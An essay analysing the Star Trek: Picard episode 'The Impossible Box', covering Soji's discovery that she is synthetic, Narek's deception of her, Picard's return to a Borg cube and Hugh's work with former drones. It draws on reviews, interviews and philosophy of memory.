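# Star Trek: Picard's "The Impossible Box": Soji's Discovery That She Is Synthetic

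## The episode and the story so far

"The Impossible Box" is the sixth episode of the first season of *Star Trek: Picard*, an American science-fiction series that ran for three seasons from 2020 to 2023. The streaming service CBS All Access, now Paramount+, released it on 27 February 2020. In the episode, Soji Asha, a young researcher who believes she is human, learns that she is synthetic. Jean-Luc Picard, the retired officer who has been looking for her since the start of the season, reaches her just after she finds out.

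The series is a sequel to *Star Trek: The Next Generation* (1987–1994), in which Patrick Stewart played Picard, captain of the starship Enterprise, and to the films that followed, ending with *Nemesis* (2002). It opens in 2399, twenty years after the events of *Nemesis*, when Picard is an old man living on his family's vineyard in France. Older *Star Trek* mostly finished a story in one episode, but this season tells a single story over ten episodes, so a newcomer who starts with the sixth needs a fair amount of explanation.

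Michael Chabon, a novelist with little television experience, was the season's showrunner, in charge of both the scripts and the production. He had created the series with Akiva Goldsman, Kirsten Beyer and Alex Kurtzman. StarTrek.com's *FIRST LOOK* (2020) credits Nick Zayas as the episode's writer and Maja Vrvilo as its director. But Chabon rewrote most of the other writers' scripts to keep the tone consistent, so any given line may be his or Zayas's.

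### The Federation, the Romulans and the Borg

KLCC (2020), an American public radio station, described the United Federation of Planets as a union of worlds, including Earth, that share democratic goals. Picard spent most of his life in Starfleet, the Federation's service for exploration and defence. He resigned fourteen years before the story begins, after synthetics attacked Mars and Starfleet then abandoned a rescue he cared about. "Synthetics" is the series' word for artificial people and workers with bodies. The Federation banned all of them in response to the attack.

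Picard wanted to rescue the Romulans, a secretive power and Starfleet's old enemy, whose home planet was in the path of a supernova. Many of the survivors are now refugees, and two of them run Picard's household. In CBS's *"The Ready Room" Breaks Down Star Trek* (2020), Chabon said he expected their presence in the house to shock long-time fans and puzzle other viewers, who would wonder what Romulans were.

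The Borg are a collective of humanoids from many species, joined to machines and to one shared mind. They assimilate captives, turning them into drones with no will of their own, and once did this to Picard. Characters in the episode disagree about whether the Borg are tyrants or a mass of victims, as Paramount+ (2020) noted in its piece on the aftershow. Most of the action takes place on the Artifact, a disabled Borg ship in the shape of a giant cube, which the Romulans control. Soji works on board, where a research project removes the machinery from former drones, or xBs.

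### Data, Maddox and the twins

Soji's history begins with Data, an android who served under Picard on the Enterprise and who was, according to the fan encyclopedia Memory Alpha, the only android of his type to enter Starfleet. Data wanted to understand human beings and become as much like them as he could. He painted, kept a cat, and once had to defend his rights as a sentient individual. In *Nemesis* he gave his life to save Picard. Before his death he had tried to copy his memories into B-4, an older and simpler android of the same make, and his friends hoped for a while that his personality would surface there, but it never did. The A.V. Club, reviewing the first episode of *Picard*, thought that including a back-up at all had been a timid choice by the film, and treated Data's death as the starting point of the new series.

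Early in his career, the scientist Bruce Maddox tried and failed to have Data declared property so that he could take him away for study. He went on to lead robotics at the Daystrom Institute, a research centre on Earth, where he recruited a younger cyberneticist, Agnes Jurati. In the season's first episode, "Remembrance", Jurati tells Picard what Maddox believed. According to Women at Warp, a *Star Trek* fan site, she explains that all of Data's memories and programming could be rebuilt from a single neuron, and that the process always yields twins.

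The process is called fractal neuronic cloning, and it has no basis in science. "Doesn't exist, we made it up," one of the creative team says in The Ready Room (2020), the official aftershow. Some descriptions loosely mention Data's cells as the raw material, but one neuron is the better-supported version, since both the creative team and Stobie's *Android Ancestry*, an article on the franchise's official site, give it. It also suits the story better. Data had a mechanical body with an artificial brain, whereas the twins have bodies of flesh and blood, so what they inherit from him must be closer to a pattern of mind than to a physique.

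Viewers learn what happened to the neuron only in the ninth episode. According to the creative team in The Ready Room, Maddox smuggled it out of the institute on the day of the ban and joined Altan Soong, the son of the man who had built Data. The two settled on Coppelius, a planet far from the usual routes, and made the first of a new line of synthetics, who then began making others. At the time of "The Impossible Box", neither Picard nor the people hunting Soji know where Coppelius is, and Soji doesn't know either, at least not in any way she can put into words.

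Isa Briones plays both twins, Dahj and Soji. She said in Inverse's *Star Trek: Picard* interview that the producers told her from the start that she didn't need to be like Data, although his code was still running through her. So she played a young woman more or less like herself and, when the script required it, added the small head tilt that fans remember from Brent Spiner's Data. Neither twin remembers being him. Each remembers a human childhood, has a career and a mother she talks to by video, and believes all of it is real.

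Maddox suspected that the public account of the ban was false, so he placed Dahj on Earth and Soji on the Artifact to find out what was behind it. Romulan assassins break into Dahj's apartment in Boston and kill her boyfriend. Something in her switches on and lets her kill them, which horrifies her. She goes to find Picard because she feels, without knowing why, that she will be safe with him. He recognises her face from a painting called "Daughter" that Data once gave him. A second team of assassins then kills her in front of him, and he learns from Jurati that she must have a twin.

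The assassins belong to the Zhat Vash, an order so secret that even Romulan spies know it mainly as a rumour. Laris, a former Romulan spy who lives in Picard's household with another Romulan, tells him that the order exists because it loathes synthetic life. As evidence of this aversion among Romulans, she points out that they have no androids and restrict their computers to purely numerical work. The order considers Dahj's killing a mistake because she died before anyone could question her, so it takes a different approach with Soji. Narek (Harry Treadaway), a Zhat Vash agent, gets onto the Artifact, begins an affair with her, and waits for her to let slip where the other synthetics are, a place his sister Narissa calls "the nest". Narissa, who ran the operation against Dahj, is impatient with the romance and gives him one more week.

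By the sixth episode, viewers have known for five weeks that Soji is synthetic, and Picard, Jurati and Narek know it too. Events on the Artifact have also hinted at it. Soji turns out to speak the language of an xB whose species nobody can name, and she moves far too fast when a disturbed Romulan patient, who has called her "the destroyer", tries to kill herself. The episode's suspense therefore comes from how Soji will find out, and from whom.

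*The Next Generation* had told a similar story before. Data meets Juliana Tainer, an android who has a dead woman's memories and was designed to age and die without learning that she is an android. Data discovers what she is after an accident. Stobie recounts that, after much thought, he decides it is better for her not to know and keeps the secret. Nobody on the Artifact considers Soji's interest in this way, and Narek wants a location from her.

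Picard, meanwhile, has asked Starfleet for a ship and been humiliatingly refused, so he hires one, La Sirena, and gathers his own crew. The ship's pilot, Cristóbal Rios, is a former Starfleet officer. Raffi Musiker was Picard's first officer during the Romulan rescue, lost her career over it and still resents him. Elnor is a young Romulan swordsman raised by nuns who swear never to lie. Picard befriended him when Elnor was a child, then abandoned him. Jurati comes too. In the fifth episode they free Maddox from a criminal who plans to sell him to the Romulans, and he tells Picard where Soji is. Jurati, his former lover, then secretly kills him in the ship's sickbay.

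### What happens in "The Impossible Box"

Narek notices that Soji has the same nightmare every night and sees it as a way to reach what she knows without triggering her defences. He feeds her doubts about her past until she discovers that her belongings, and her life with them, are a recent fabrication. He leads her through the dream in a Romulan meditation until she describes the sky of the world where her makers live. He then tells her that she is not real, locks her in the room and releases radiation to kill her. The danger activates her hidden strength, as it did Dahj's, and she breaks out through the floor. Picard is already aboard, badly shaken at being on a Borg ship again. Hugh, an xB he once helped who now heads the project, is looking after him, and the two find Soji as she runs. Hugh leads them to a chamber once meant for the Borg Queen, which has a transporter with a range of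 40,000 light years. Picard and Soji use it to escape to the planet Nepenthe, where old friends of his live.

The episode also follows three smaller stories. Jurati lies to Picard about how Maddox died, as ComicBook.com's *Star Trek* recap (2020) notes, and the crew take her obvious distress for grief. Raffi, drunk and miserable after her son has turned her away, persuades an old Starfleet acquaintance to issue Picard diplomatic credentials. Without them, the Romulans could refuse him entry. Elnor, told to stay on La Sirena, beams over anyway and remains behind with Hugh to cover the escape. StarTrek.com's *Recap* treats that parting as a reconciliation between Elnor and Picard. This reading has some merit, though Picard is also leaving Elnor behind for the second time.

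Jurati's lie has the longest-lasting consequences. The next episode reveals that the head of Starfleet security, secretly a Zhat Vash agent, had shown her a vision of what synthetic life might do and recruited her to stop it. Jurati is therefore aboard Picard's ship under instructions to help destroy Soji, whom he has gone to save.

### What the makers wanted from the season

In interviews, the makers repeatedly described two aims. The first was to finish Data's story. In Paste's *Star Trek* interview after the finale, Goldsman described Data's death in *Nemesis* as unresolved and said the chance to return to it had generated much of the season. He wanted to know what twenty years of guilt over someone else's sacrifice would do to a man like Picard. In TrekToday's *Chabon And Goldsman On Picard*, he called a last conversation between Picard and Data one of the season's "great organizing ideas".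 They have that conversation in the finale, inside a computer simulation that holds a copy of Data's mind, and Data asks Picard to switch it off.

Chabon's recollections support Goldsman's account on the main point, though they suggest the planning may have been less tidy than Goldsman remembered. In TrekCore's *Star Trek* roundup (2020), Chabon said that the writers knew early that the season would lead to such a meeting, and that at one stage they were discussing perhaps 25 different endings. Spiner's one condition was that they not "un-kill" Data. The third season, under a different showrunner, nevertheless brought Data back.

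The second aim was political, and it came largely from Stewart. He had little wish to play Picard again, and he now found the world of *The Next Generation* "too perfect and too protected", as he told Variety in an interview that Gizmodo and The Mary Sue both quoted. He described the new series as his response to Brexit and to Donald Trump's presidency, and asked why the Federation had not changed if Britain and America could turn inward. In an interview carried by KLCC, he said the European Union had always seemed to him a step towards a real Federation of Planets, and that Britain's decision to leave made him angry and embarrassed. He told Esquire that he wanted the audience to sense a "national failure" as well as a personal one. The clearest result is the abandoned Romulans, and the makers drew on images of Syrian refugees to portray them.

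Soji serves both aims, since she is what remains of Data and also a person whom the frightened Federation has outlawed. Goldsman told Paste that *Star Trek* is always about how one sees the person across the table, and that synthetics were this year's "other". The writers pushed the idea as far as they could in the finale, where Picard dies and wakes in a synthetic body, and Goldsman asks viewers whether they feel any differently about him. They may not, but Soji is a harder test because viewers had known her for only a few weeks, while most had known Picard for thirty years.

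Many fans said the result was too dark for *Star Trek*. Goldsman replied that any story of redemption looks dark in its first act. Chabon, in remarks collected by TrekCore, attributed the complaint to the serial format. He said viewers used to accept a troubled character or a touch of dystopia as long as the episode restored order by the end, but now they had to wait weeks. That probably explains some of the impatience, but it doesn't address objections to the change in the Federation itself, which Stewart had asked for and which had the Federation abandon refugees and outlaw a class of people.

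## How Soji finds out that she is synthetic

Soji uncovers much of the truth herself, but Narek decides when she starts looking. Two episodes earlier, he told her that the ship she remembers taking from Earth in May 2396 has no record of her as a passenger. According to Memory Alpha, she thought he was accusing her of lying and got angry. By "The Impossible Box", she is less sure of herself and keeps having the same bad dream.

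### The dream and the puzzle box

In the dream, a young girl walks through a dark house on a stormy night, clutching a stuffed toy and calling for her father. She opens the door of his workshop and glimpses him behind some orchids. He shouts her name, and Soji wakes up beside Narek. She can't tell whether she is remembering something or making it up. Narek presses her for more, but she turns the conversation to his secrets, including the true name that a Romulan shares only with a partner.

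Narek later explains his theory to Narissa, in a scene that Women at Warp recaps. He says a synthetic brain is always trying to form the most efficient connections. Soji firmly believes she is human but has growing evidence that she isn't, and Narek thinks the dream is her attempt to reconcile the two. If he is right, the dream may reveal what she knows about her origins. He can also ask about it safely, because a lover's questions about a nightmare pose no obvious threat.

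Narissa suspects a simple malfunction and would rather kill Soji now, as Keith DeCandido notes in his review for Reactor. But Narek's view has a precedent in Data, who didn't need sleep but often slept so that he could run a dreaming program.

During this argument Narek shows his sister, Narissa, how to open a *tan zhekran*, a wooden Romulan puzzle box. In the exchange, quoted on TV Tropes, a wiki about storytelling devices, Narissa says the box has only ever made her think of smashing it with a hammer to get at the prize. Narek says that the key is to understand what is keeping it closed, and to move each piece very slightly. The box opens, and inside is a tiny sculpture of a woman covering her eyes. Jörg Hillebrand and Bernd Schneider, in *Observations in PIC*, a catalogue of the episode's sets and props, take her to be Soji, who can't yet see the whole truth.

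### Seventy seconds and 37 months

Narek suggests that Soji ask her mother about the dream, since they talk every night. She means to, but falls asleep during the call. He then tells her that each of those calls has lasted exactly 70 seconds. The Romulans monitor all traffic in and out of the Artifact and their system flags anything odd, so he could know this without spying on her in particular.

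So Soji calls again, determined to stay awake. Her mother says that her father is busy in his lab, as usual, and that Soji seems tired and should lie down. Soji feels an overwhelming need to sleep. She stabs her hand with a tool from her desk, which keeps her awake for a moment, but her mother repeats the suggestion and Soji passes out.

The woman on the call is a hologram with no real person behind it. Hillebrand and Schneider point out the clusters of coloured pixels that appear as the image changes. DeCandido calls her the "Mom AI", which is probably right, although the episode doesn't explain where the program runs or who maintains it. Its purpose is clearer, since each call leaves Soji feeling that she has spoken to her family and ends before she can ask them anything difficult.

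When she wakes up this time, she still remembers what happened. She takes out her diaries, her photographs, her childhood toy and the necklace she believes her father gave her, and scans them with a dating device. They are all about 37 months old, so they were made in or around 2396, the year she thinks she left home as a grown woman. DeCandido wonders whether Maddox made a mistake here, but concedes that people seldom check the age of their keepsakes.

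The scan proves that the objects are new, but it can't show how old Soji is. A human with tampered memories might own the same forgeries. Narek offers Soji this explanation when she comes to him in a panic. He suggests that someone may have implanted false memories in her and may be using her to find something on the Artifact. This is nearly true, but he leaves out that there was never an earlier Soji whose memories needed replacing.

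Narek poses as a worried boyfriend when he tells Soji about the missing passenger record and the 70-second calls, while Narissa waits for the result. He deceives her about himself, but these facts are true, and most of what she comes to doubt is false. Metawitches, a site that publishes long recaps, calls his treatment of her gaslighting, though the word usually means making people doubt things that are true, which Narek hardly has to do.

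### Why Maddox gave her a false life

Maddox wanted the twins' cover to be perfect while they looked into the ban. According to Memory Alpha, he programmed them to forget they were synthetic and to believe they had grown up in Seattle with a father who bred orchids. He then made matching props, including a lunchbox with a cartoon character on it.

Soji gathered information for him without realising it. In an earlier episode, Hugh asks how she read a Romulan file he can't access, and she says that she just asked to see it, because people are usually happy to help. Her ignorance is an advantage in an agent, because she can't confess under questioning and her colleagues like her for her sincere interest in them.

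Soji's ignorance also leaves her unable to protect herself. Metawitches names Maddox as the villain of the season for sending both twins into danger without their knowledge or consent, and argues that Soji would have been better at her mission, and much harder for Narek to use, if she had known about it. The location of the other synthetics turns up in her dream, so her ignorance didn't keep it safe, though Maddox might have argued that it did.

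### The Zhal Makh

Narek proposes the Zhal Makh, a guided meditation normally closed to outsiders. An officer at the door objects to Soji entering, and Narek threatens to have him demoted. According to TV Tropes, the two men arranged this quarrel beforehand so that she wouldn't suspect a trap. Inside, lights surround a winding path painted on a wooden floor. Narek tells Soji his true name as a gesture of trust, and she takes off her boots and starts to walk the path.

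Soji goes back through the dream, describing it aloud as she follows the path. This time, when her father shouts, Narek gets her to keep going. She pushes past the orchids and sees that her father's face is a blur. On the workbench she sees herself as a wooden doll, in pieces. Narek asks what else is there. She looks up through the skylight and sees two dark red moons surrounded by lightning. Narissa, listening in another room, now has enough to begin searching for the planet.

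The moons in Soji's dream are real. *I Noticed a Little Turbulence* (2020), a review of the ninth episode, identifies the synthetics' home as the planet she remembered. The dream therefore mixes an invented childhood with at least one true memory, presumably from the short time she spent on the planet before Maddox took her away.

The doll can't be a memory in the same sense, since Soji's body is flesh and blood, not carved wood. Hillebrand and Schneider trace it to Pinocchio, the wooden puppet who longs to be human, and they find wood throughout the episode, from the creaking floor of the dream house to Narek's box. Riker, Picard's former first officer, twice compared Data to Pinocchio. Soji's story reverses Pinocchio's, because she has always believed she was human and now learns that she is synthetic.

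Rebecca Rosen, writing in the health-humanities journal *Synapsis*, compares the doll with B-4, the older android who lies dismantled in a drawer in the season's first episode. B-4's parts are jumbled and his eyes stare at nothing, while the doll's parts lie in anatomical order, as if ready for assembly, and its eyes are open and focused. Rosen reads the orchids behind the doll as a sign of cultivation and manipulation, but she takes the doll's gaze as a challenge. In her view, a being that watches and judges its own creation must be a person.

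Her comparison of the two bodies is persuasive, and the doll's open eyes also make a good contrast with the figurine that covers hers. But the conclusion goes further than the image supports. The doll only appears to look, while Soji sees it and is horrified. Her horror is a better reason than the doll's eyes to think that Soji is someone. The dream can't show whether being someone also gives her rights.

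Soji asks Narek what it means. He kisses her and says, "You're not real. You never were." Then he puts down the puzzle box, walks out and locks the doors. The box opens and releases a red radioactive mist. Soji bangs on the door, falls to her knees and tries to crawl away, and then she activates. She tears open the floor and drops into the space between the decks. Outside the shielded room, the ship's sensors can find her again, so the Romulan guards, Picard and Hugh all go after her.

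### Is she "not real"?

Narek conflates several claims in one sentence: that somebody made Soji, that her childhood never happened, and, most cruelly, that she has no experiences of her own, so he is killing nobody.

Somebody did make Soji. Neither the scan nor a dream about a doll is enough to prove it, but she has now ripped up the floor of a Borg ship with her hands, and later episodes confirm it. Her childhood is false too. The scan is strong evidence of this because every record of her childhood dates from about the same time, as does the toy she carries in the dream.

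Nothing in the episode supports the remaining claim. Soji is frightened, hurts her own hand to stay awake, and pleads with Narek through a locked door. This behaviour alone wouldn't settle whether a real machine had feelings, but Soji is a character in a drama, and the episode also shows her experience from the inside. Viewers see her dream, and when she comes round after the call, they see the photograph on her desk blurred, through her half-open eyes.

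Narissa has already sneered at Narek for loving a program, correcting herself from "her" to "it". Tell-Tale TV's review suggests that he says the line to convince himself as much as to hurt Soji. His tears outside the door fit this reading.

If Soji is someone, how much of her remembered life belongs to her? John Locke argued in the 1690s that a person's past extends as far back as their consciousness of it, so that memory makes the child and the adult one person. Taken at face value, this gives Soji about two decades in Seattle. Locke saw that someone might remember doing what they never did, and he trusted in God's goodness to prevent it, but Soji's maker gave her such memories on purpose. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker's 1970 idea of "quasi-memory" helps more. I have a quasi-memory when I seem to remember an experience that somebody really had, and my impression comes from it in the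 right way, even if that somebody wasn't me. If Maddox had copied the childhood of a real girl in Seattle, Soji would have quasi-memories of that girl's life. As far as the series tells us, he invented it, so nobody ever walked down the corridor Soji remembers, and her memories of it fail even this looser test. Her own past therefore covers about three years, including her work, her friendship with Hugh and her affair with Narek. It also includes every time in those years that she thought fondly of Seattle, because she really did the remembering even though the events never happened. The false memories have also had real effects on her. Her room has pictures on its walls inspired by the native art of the Pacific Northwest. She probably painted them herself, and if so they are hers, even though she didn't grow up there.

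Soji is running from the guards when Picard catches up with her. She asks whether he knows her, the same question Dahj once asked him. He holds out Dahj's necklace, which is identical to Soji's. She has learned that day that hers can't be a present from her childhood, but the matching necklace is still good evidence that she has a twin. StarTrek.com's *Recap* suggests that she may follow Picard because of the same programming that led Dahj to him, but Dahj went looking for him, whereas Soji hesitates even with guards closing in. DeCandido suspects that she listens only because of the necklace, which seems more likely.

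Rosen writes that neither twin knows she is artificial until she meets Picard. This is fairly accurate for Dahj but wrong for Soji, who by then has found the forgeries, seen the doll, heard Narek's verdict and broken through the floor. Meeting Picard doesn't complete her discovery either. He is in too much of a hurry to explain anything, and she leaves the Artifact still hoping that she is human.

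### How reviewers judged her story

DeCandido thought this was the best episode of the series so far, and Space.com agreed. He had not been impressed by Isa Briones as Dahj, but he liked her growing frustration as Soji and her reluctance to trust Picard. He also admired the title, which he applies to three boxes: the Artifact, Narek's puzzle, and Soji herself, who is full of locked potential and false memories. All three open in the episode, as Picard finds hope on a Borg ship, Narek gets the prize out of his puzzle, and Soji learns what she is.

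The pattern is neat, but Narek was the first to think of Soji as a box. He tells his sister so, and he cares about the contents because he wants to hand them over. A script that shares his comparison risks treating her the same way, and Den of Geek's reviewer, who gave the episode three out of five, had a similar complaint. The reviewer felt that six episodes had revealed less about Soji than one had about Dahj, and that she remained a blank slate on which other characters projected their opinions of synthetics. The review's best example comes after the escape, when Soji stands quietly while Picard and Hugh discuss the room they are in, as if someone had pressed "pause" on her feelings, even though her lover tried to kill her minutes earlier.

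The Spool's reviewer had a different complaint, that the ideas were good but the delivery was blunt, with speeches suited to an older, stagier *Star Trek*. The reviewer also joked that anyone who drank whenever the camera lingered on Narek's puzzle would soon be very drunk, but still found "a certain power" in the doll and the faceless father.

The objection about the puzzle box is fair, since Narek explains the metaphor aloud and then carries the box around for the rest of the episode. Den of Geek's charge is only partly fair. When Soji fights off sleep and then searches her room, she is investigating her own life alone, and nobody else in the episode shows more determination. Narek regains control in the Zhal Makh. The fan review *1-06. The Impossible Box* (2022) calls that scene the episode's best and says it sums up their whole relationship, because he is gentle throughout while trying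 to get something from her. But the script has no room left for what she feels afterwards, which has to wait until the next week's episode.

### Recovery on Nepenthe

On Nepenthe, Picard and Soji walk into the woods and meet Kestra, the teenage daughter of Riker and Deanna Troi, the Enterprise's former counsellor. Kestra asks who Soji's father is. Picard says Data, and Kestra cheerfully asks Soji whether she's an android. According to Memory Alpha, this is when Soji fully understands that she is synthetic. She says that her body, her parents and her sister were all fake, and Picard has to tell her that Dahj was real and is dead.

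Kestra helps Soji the most. According to Metawitches, she keeps asking Soji questions, such as whether she can bend steel and whether she has mucus, which Data didn't have. She also tells Soji stories about Data. Her questions and stories are tactless but honest, and they make being an android sound ordinary. Riker recognises Data's head tilt in Soji and works out on his own who she is. He then tells Picard that his habit of controlling everyone won't do with a young person in her position.

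Troi gives Soji a tomato from the garden, the first food she has eaten that didn't come out of a machine. Soji says real is much better, but Troi, whose son has died, tells her it isn't always. Soji then admits that the family's kindness makes her trust them less, because Narek was kind too. When Picard mocks the idea that anyone would stage such an elaborate deception, she shoves him aside. Troi tells him he deserved it and should be patient with her and curious.

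At dinner Picard tries again, and tells Soji that she has given him a reason to live. This persuades her to describe the two moons, and a friend of Kestra's identifies the planet. Metawitches objects that being Picard's mission shouldn't reassure Soji, because she was Narek's mission too. But unlike Narek, Picard has told her who he thinks she is and let her decide how much to say. Kestra gives her a broken compass, and Soji leaves with Picard to look for her home.

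Later seasons did little with Soji. The second sent her on a goodwill tour for synthetics with Jurati. The third dropped a planned scene between her and Data, which its showrunner, Terry Matalas, told MovieWeb the production couldn't afford.

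## Picard's return to a Borg cube

While Soji scans her belongings, Picard is traveling to a Borg cube. He has not been aboard one since the Borg captured him more than thirty years ago.

### What the Borg did to him

In "The Best of Both Worlds", a two-part story from 1990, Borg drones seize Picard from the bridge of his ship and assimilate him. They name him Locutus and make him their spokesman. They take everything he knows about Starfleet and use it to destroy a fleet at Wolf 359. Amy Norgard (2024), in *Artificial Life, Divinity, and Mythology in Star Trek*, puts the dead at 11,000. Picard's crew eventually rescue him, and the ship's doctor removes his Borg implants.

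In the next episode, "Family", Picard breaks down in front of his brother because he wasn't strong enough to stop the Borg. In "I, Borg" (1992), the Enterprise rescues an injured young drone, and Picard plans to send him home carrying a program that would destroy the collective. The crew befriend the drone and name him Hugh. Picard gives up the plan only after he poses as Locutus and Hugh refuses his orders. In the film *First Contact* (1996), the Borg overrun much of the Enterprise. Picard tells his crew to shoot colleagues who have been assimilated, and he won't give up the ship until a woman named Lily Sloane compares him to Captain Ahab hunting his whale.

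Stewart therefore exaggerated when he said, in the Los Angeles Times' *How novelist Michael Chabon lured Patrick Stewart back to the 'Star Trek'* (2020), that the experience had left "no real residue" in the older stories. He was closer to the truth when he said that Picard had never had the chance to talk about it or reckon with it. Apart from a few episodes and one film, Picard goes back to work. In the fifth episode of the new series, he admits to Seven of Nine, a former drone from *Voyager*, that he hasn't recovered all of his humanity.

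### From "metastasize" to "victims"

On the way to the Artifact, Jurati suggests that a cube cut off from the collective might have changed. Picard replies furiously that the Borg assimilate whole civilisations in hours. Space.com quotes him as saying, "They don't change! They metastasize." He compares the Borg to a cancer and ignores the people within the collective, although he was once one of them.

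Picard retreats to a holographic copy of his study and searches for information about the cube. Two pictures of Hugh come up, one from his youth and one recent, and then a picture of Locutus. The camera moves until Locutus's image on the transparent screen covers Picard's face. Picard touches the places where his implants used to be.

The diplomatic pass that Raffi obtains covers only him, so he beams over alone. Flashbacks start at once, and according to TrekNews they include the Borg queen, the individual who directs the collective. He stumbles towards the edge of a high walkway, and two figures with Borg scars grab his arms. DeCandido points out that the director, Maja Vrvilo, positions them exactly like the drones who marched Picard through the cube in 1990. Anyone who remembers the old scene is likely to make Picard's mistake and think that he is being captured again. Then a voice tells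 him that they don't want him to fall. It is Hugh, and the two figures are xBs. (Space.com and Gizmodo Australia both wondered why nobody had put up a railing.)

Hugh is delighted to see Picard and offers to help before he knows what Picard wants. He admits that the place is hard to bear, but reminds Picard that it is no longer a Borg cube and that Picard is no longer Locutus. *Recap* praises Hugh for offering this support without condescending to Picard or expecting too much of him. Hugh then takes Picard to the ward where staff treat the former drones. Picard had never imagined that anyone could reverse assimilation on this scale. He tells Hugh that the project shows the Borg are underneath "victims, not monsters".

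Picard's two statements are less contradictory than they sound, because the collective might be incapable of change even though the people trapped in it can be freed. Telltale TV's reviewer draws this distinction, arguing that the drones are the most hated people in the galaxy but aren't responsible for what the Borg made them do. Picard has always had reason to believe this about himself, and now has reason to believe it about Hugh and Seven, but on the ward he has to believe it about strangers.

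Hugh then tells Picard that the xBs are as helpless as before and merely serve a different queen now. As a Federation citizen, Hugh can leave whenever he likes, but his patients are under Romulan control. He suggests that things might change if the great Jean-Luc Picard argued for free Borg. *Recap* describes this as Hugh's own agenda, while The Daily Dot's reviewer doesn't think it is an ulterior motive. The order of events supports The Daily Dot, since Hugh has already promised his help by then. He also drops the subject to look for Soji when he learns that she has missed work.

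Critics disagreed about how much this part of the episode achieves. Gizmodo Australia's reviewer thought that Picard's fear had hardened into prejudice, and that he was able to hold on to it because he'd had Starfleet's best people to rescue him and surgeons to remove his scars quickly, while the xBs had neither. This is harsh on a man in the middle of a panic attack, but "I, Borg" supports it, since Picard planned to send Hugh home with a program that would have destroyed the collective and killed every captive in it.

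The A.V. Club's *Things pick up as Star Trek* is much less enthusiastic about the visit. The reviewer had expected Picard to end up on the cube and be upset there since the first episode revealed it, and he found "no depth" in the result. He also thought it bizarre that the Romulans insist on beaming Picard to a spot where he must stand alone with his flashbacks for several minutes. He is right about the arrival, which is contrived and predictable. The hospital ward is less predictable, and it gives Picard something to do besides suffer. Picard's change of heart is fast, but he has had the evidence for decades.

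### Why the makers changed the Borg

Chabon traced the idea to seeing *First Contact* in the cinema. In remarks to Variety that ComicBook.com reprinted, he said he was upset when Picard told the crew that their assimilated friends were no longer the people they knew and had to be killed. Chabon thought this was plainly false, because the audience had already seen Picard assimilated and restored.

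Chabon objects to the film's crew deciding that an assimilated friend no longer exists, rather than to their shooting the friend in self-defence. The crew are under attack and have no safe way to restore anybody. He returned to this objection when Stewart insisted that nothing from the old series could come back unchanged. The writers decided to treat assimilation as a trauma and to take seriously the former drones' claim to be treated like any other sentient being.

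Jonathan Del Arco, who had played Hugh in 1992, had to work out how the nearly thirty years since would have affected the character. The producers told him Hugh was "broken", and he recalled on CBS's aftershow that he had no idea how to play that. Most of his research was on Holocaust survivors. He told Bleeding Cool that he had listened to hours of interviews with them, studied the psychology of survivors, and drawn on his experience of watching friends die during the AIDS crisis.

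Del Arco had used that experience once before. In *Picard's Jonathan del Arco discusses that hug, Hugh's journey, and inspiration*, an interview with Swapna Krishna, he explained that he had been widowed for about a year when he read the script of "I, Borg". His partner, who died of AIDS, had dementia that left him open-hearted and full of wonder near the end, and Del Arco played the young Hugh like him. He said the older Hugh was more like himself, someone who lives with survivor's guilt and gets on with things.

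The script gave Picard and Hugh's meeting about a quarter of a page and didn't include their embrace. Stewart felt the two men needed some kind of greeting, and Del Arco asked if he could hug him. Del Arco was thinking of how people hold each other at international airports after twenty years apart, and of his own father, who had died 17 years earlier. He couldn't see Stewart's face during the hug and only discovered Picard's joyful laugh when he watched the clip.

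### The queen's transporter

Once the guards are chasing Soji, Picard can't get her back to La Sirena. Hugh takes them to a hidden chamber, which Picard immediately recognises as the queen's cell, although neither man has been in one before. Both know what it looks like and what it is for because the Borg put that knowledge into every drone, and it stayed when the implants came out. DeCandido notes that Picard had used such leftover knowledge against the Borg before, in "I, Borg" and *First Contact* among other stories.

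The transporter there, called a spatial trajector, lets the queen escape in an emergency. The device comes from the Sikarians, a people whom the crew of *Voyager* meet in a 1995 episode. The crew, stranded some 70,000 light years from home, ask for it, but the Sikarians refuse to share it. The Borg later assimilated the Sikarians and took the technology.

Picard's worst experience therefore saves his life and Soji's, though that doesn't make it worth having, and the escape also depends on another people's catastrophe. An hour earlier he could hardly stand up on this ship. Now he uses what the Borg left in his head without stopping to be horrified by it. When an xB calls him Locutus on the way, he hesitates briefly and then keeps going.

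Hugh stays behind to hide their destination. In the next episode Narissa has some of his xB patients shot in front of him when he won't tell her where Soji went, and later she kills him. In the eighth episode the Romulans blow the drones still in stasis into space. In an interview that TrekCore excerpted, Chabon defended Hugh's death as meaningful because Hugh died doing what he had tried to do all his adult life, helping former Borg. That is true of Hugh, but most of the drones die asleep, before anyone could help them. The season also doesn't show Picard making the public case for the xBs that Hugh had asked him to make.

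### The xBs and Soji

Soji's job is to help former drones recover the lives they had before the Borg took them. She is good at it and kind to her patients. She then discovers that she is synthetic and has no earlier life of her own to recover.

She still has a good deal in common with them. Someone altered their minds without asking and then used them. The Borg turned Picard's knowledge against Starfleet, and Maddox made Soji his unwitting spy. When Soji sees the trajector, she instantly knows its range, though nobody has taught it to her. DeCandido guesses that her activation has opened up a store of data, perhaps including *Voyager*'s logs. For a moment she, Picard and Hugh are all relying on things they know but never learned.

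Other people also fear all of them for what they are, but this likeness is weaker because the drones did kill and capture people, even if they had no choice. Soji has done neither, and the Romulans hate her for what they believe synthetics will do in the future.

The comparison between Soji and the xBs fails when it comes to treatment. An xB once had a name, a language and probably a family. The Borg forced their machinery on that person, and surgeons can remove much of it and hope to find someone underneath. Soji has no earlier self, so if a doctor removed everything Maddox put into her, nobody would be left. Her false memories were imposed on her, but her strength, quick mind and body are her own.

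Hugh is a better guide for Soji than most of his patients are. In "I, Borg" nobody finds out who he was before the Borg, and he builds a self from what comes afterwards, beginning with a name that the Enterprise crew gives him. "A new name can be the first step to a new identity," he says, in a line that opens Women at Warp's recap. He becomes the most decent person on the Artifact without recovering his childhood. But he presumably had a childhood, which the Borg took from him, while Soji has lost only the belief that she had one, which is painful in a different way.

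The makers filmed a scene that would have brought the xBs and the synthetics together after the Artifact crashes on the synthetics' planet. According to TrekToday's *Chabon Answers Fan Questions About Star Trek*, Ramdha, the Romulan xB who had called Soji "the destroyer", and other xBs were to begin forming a community with the synthetics. Chabon said they couldn't find a place for the scene and didn't think losing it hurt much, but added, "Maybe we were wrong!" I think they probably were, because without it viewers had to learn from Chabon's answers to fans that somebody had arranged for the xBs' safety.

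### Picard's synthetic body

In the finale, Picard, who has a fatal brain disease, dies after defending the synthetics. Jurati and Altan Soong transfer his mind into an artificial body that Soong had been building for himself. Picard at first worries that they have made him immortal, but they assure him they haven't.

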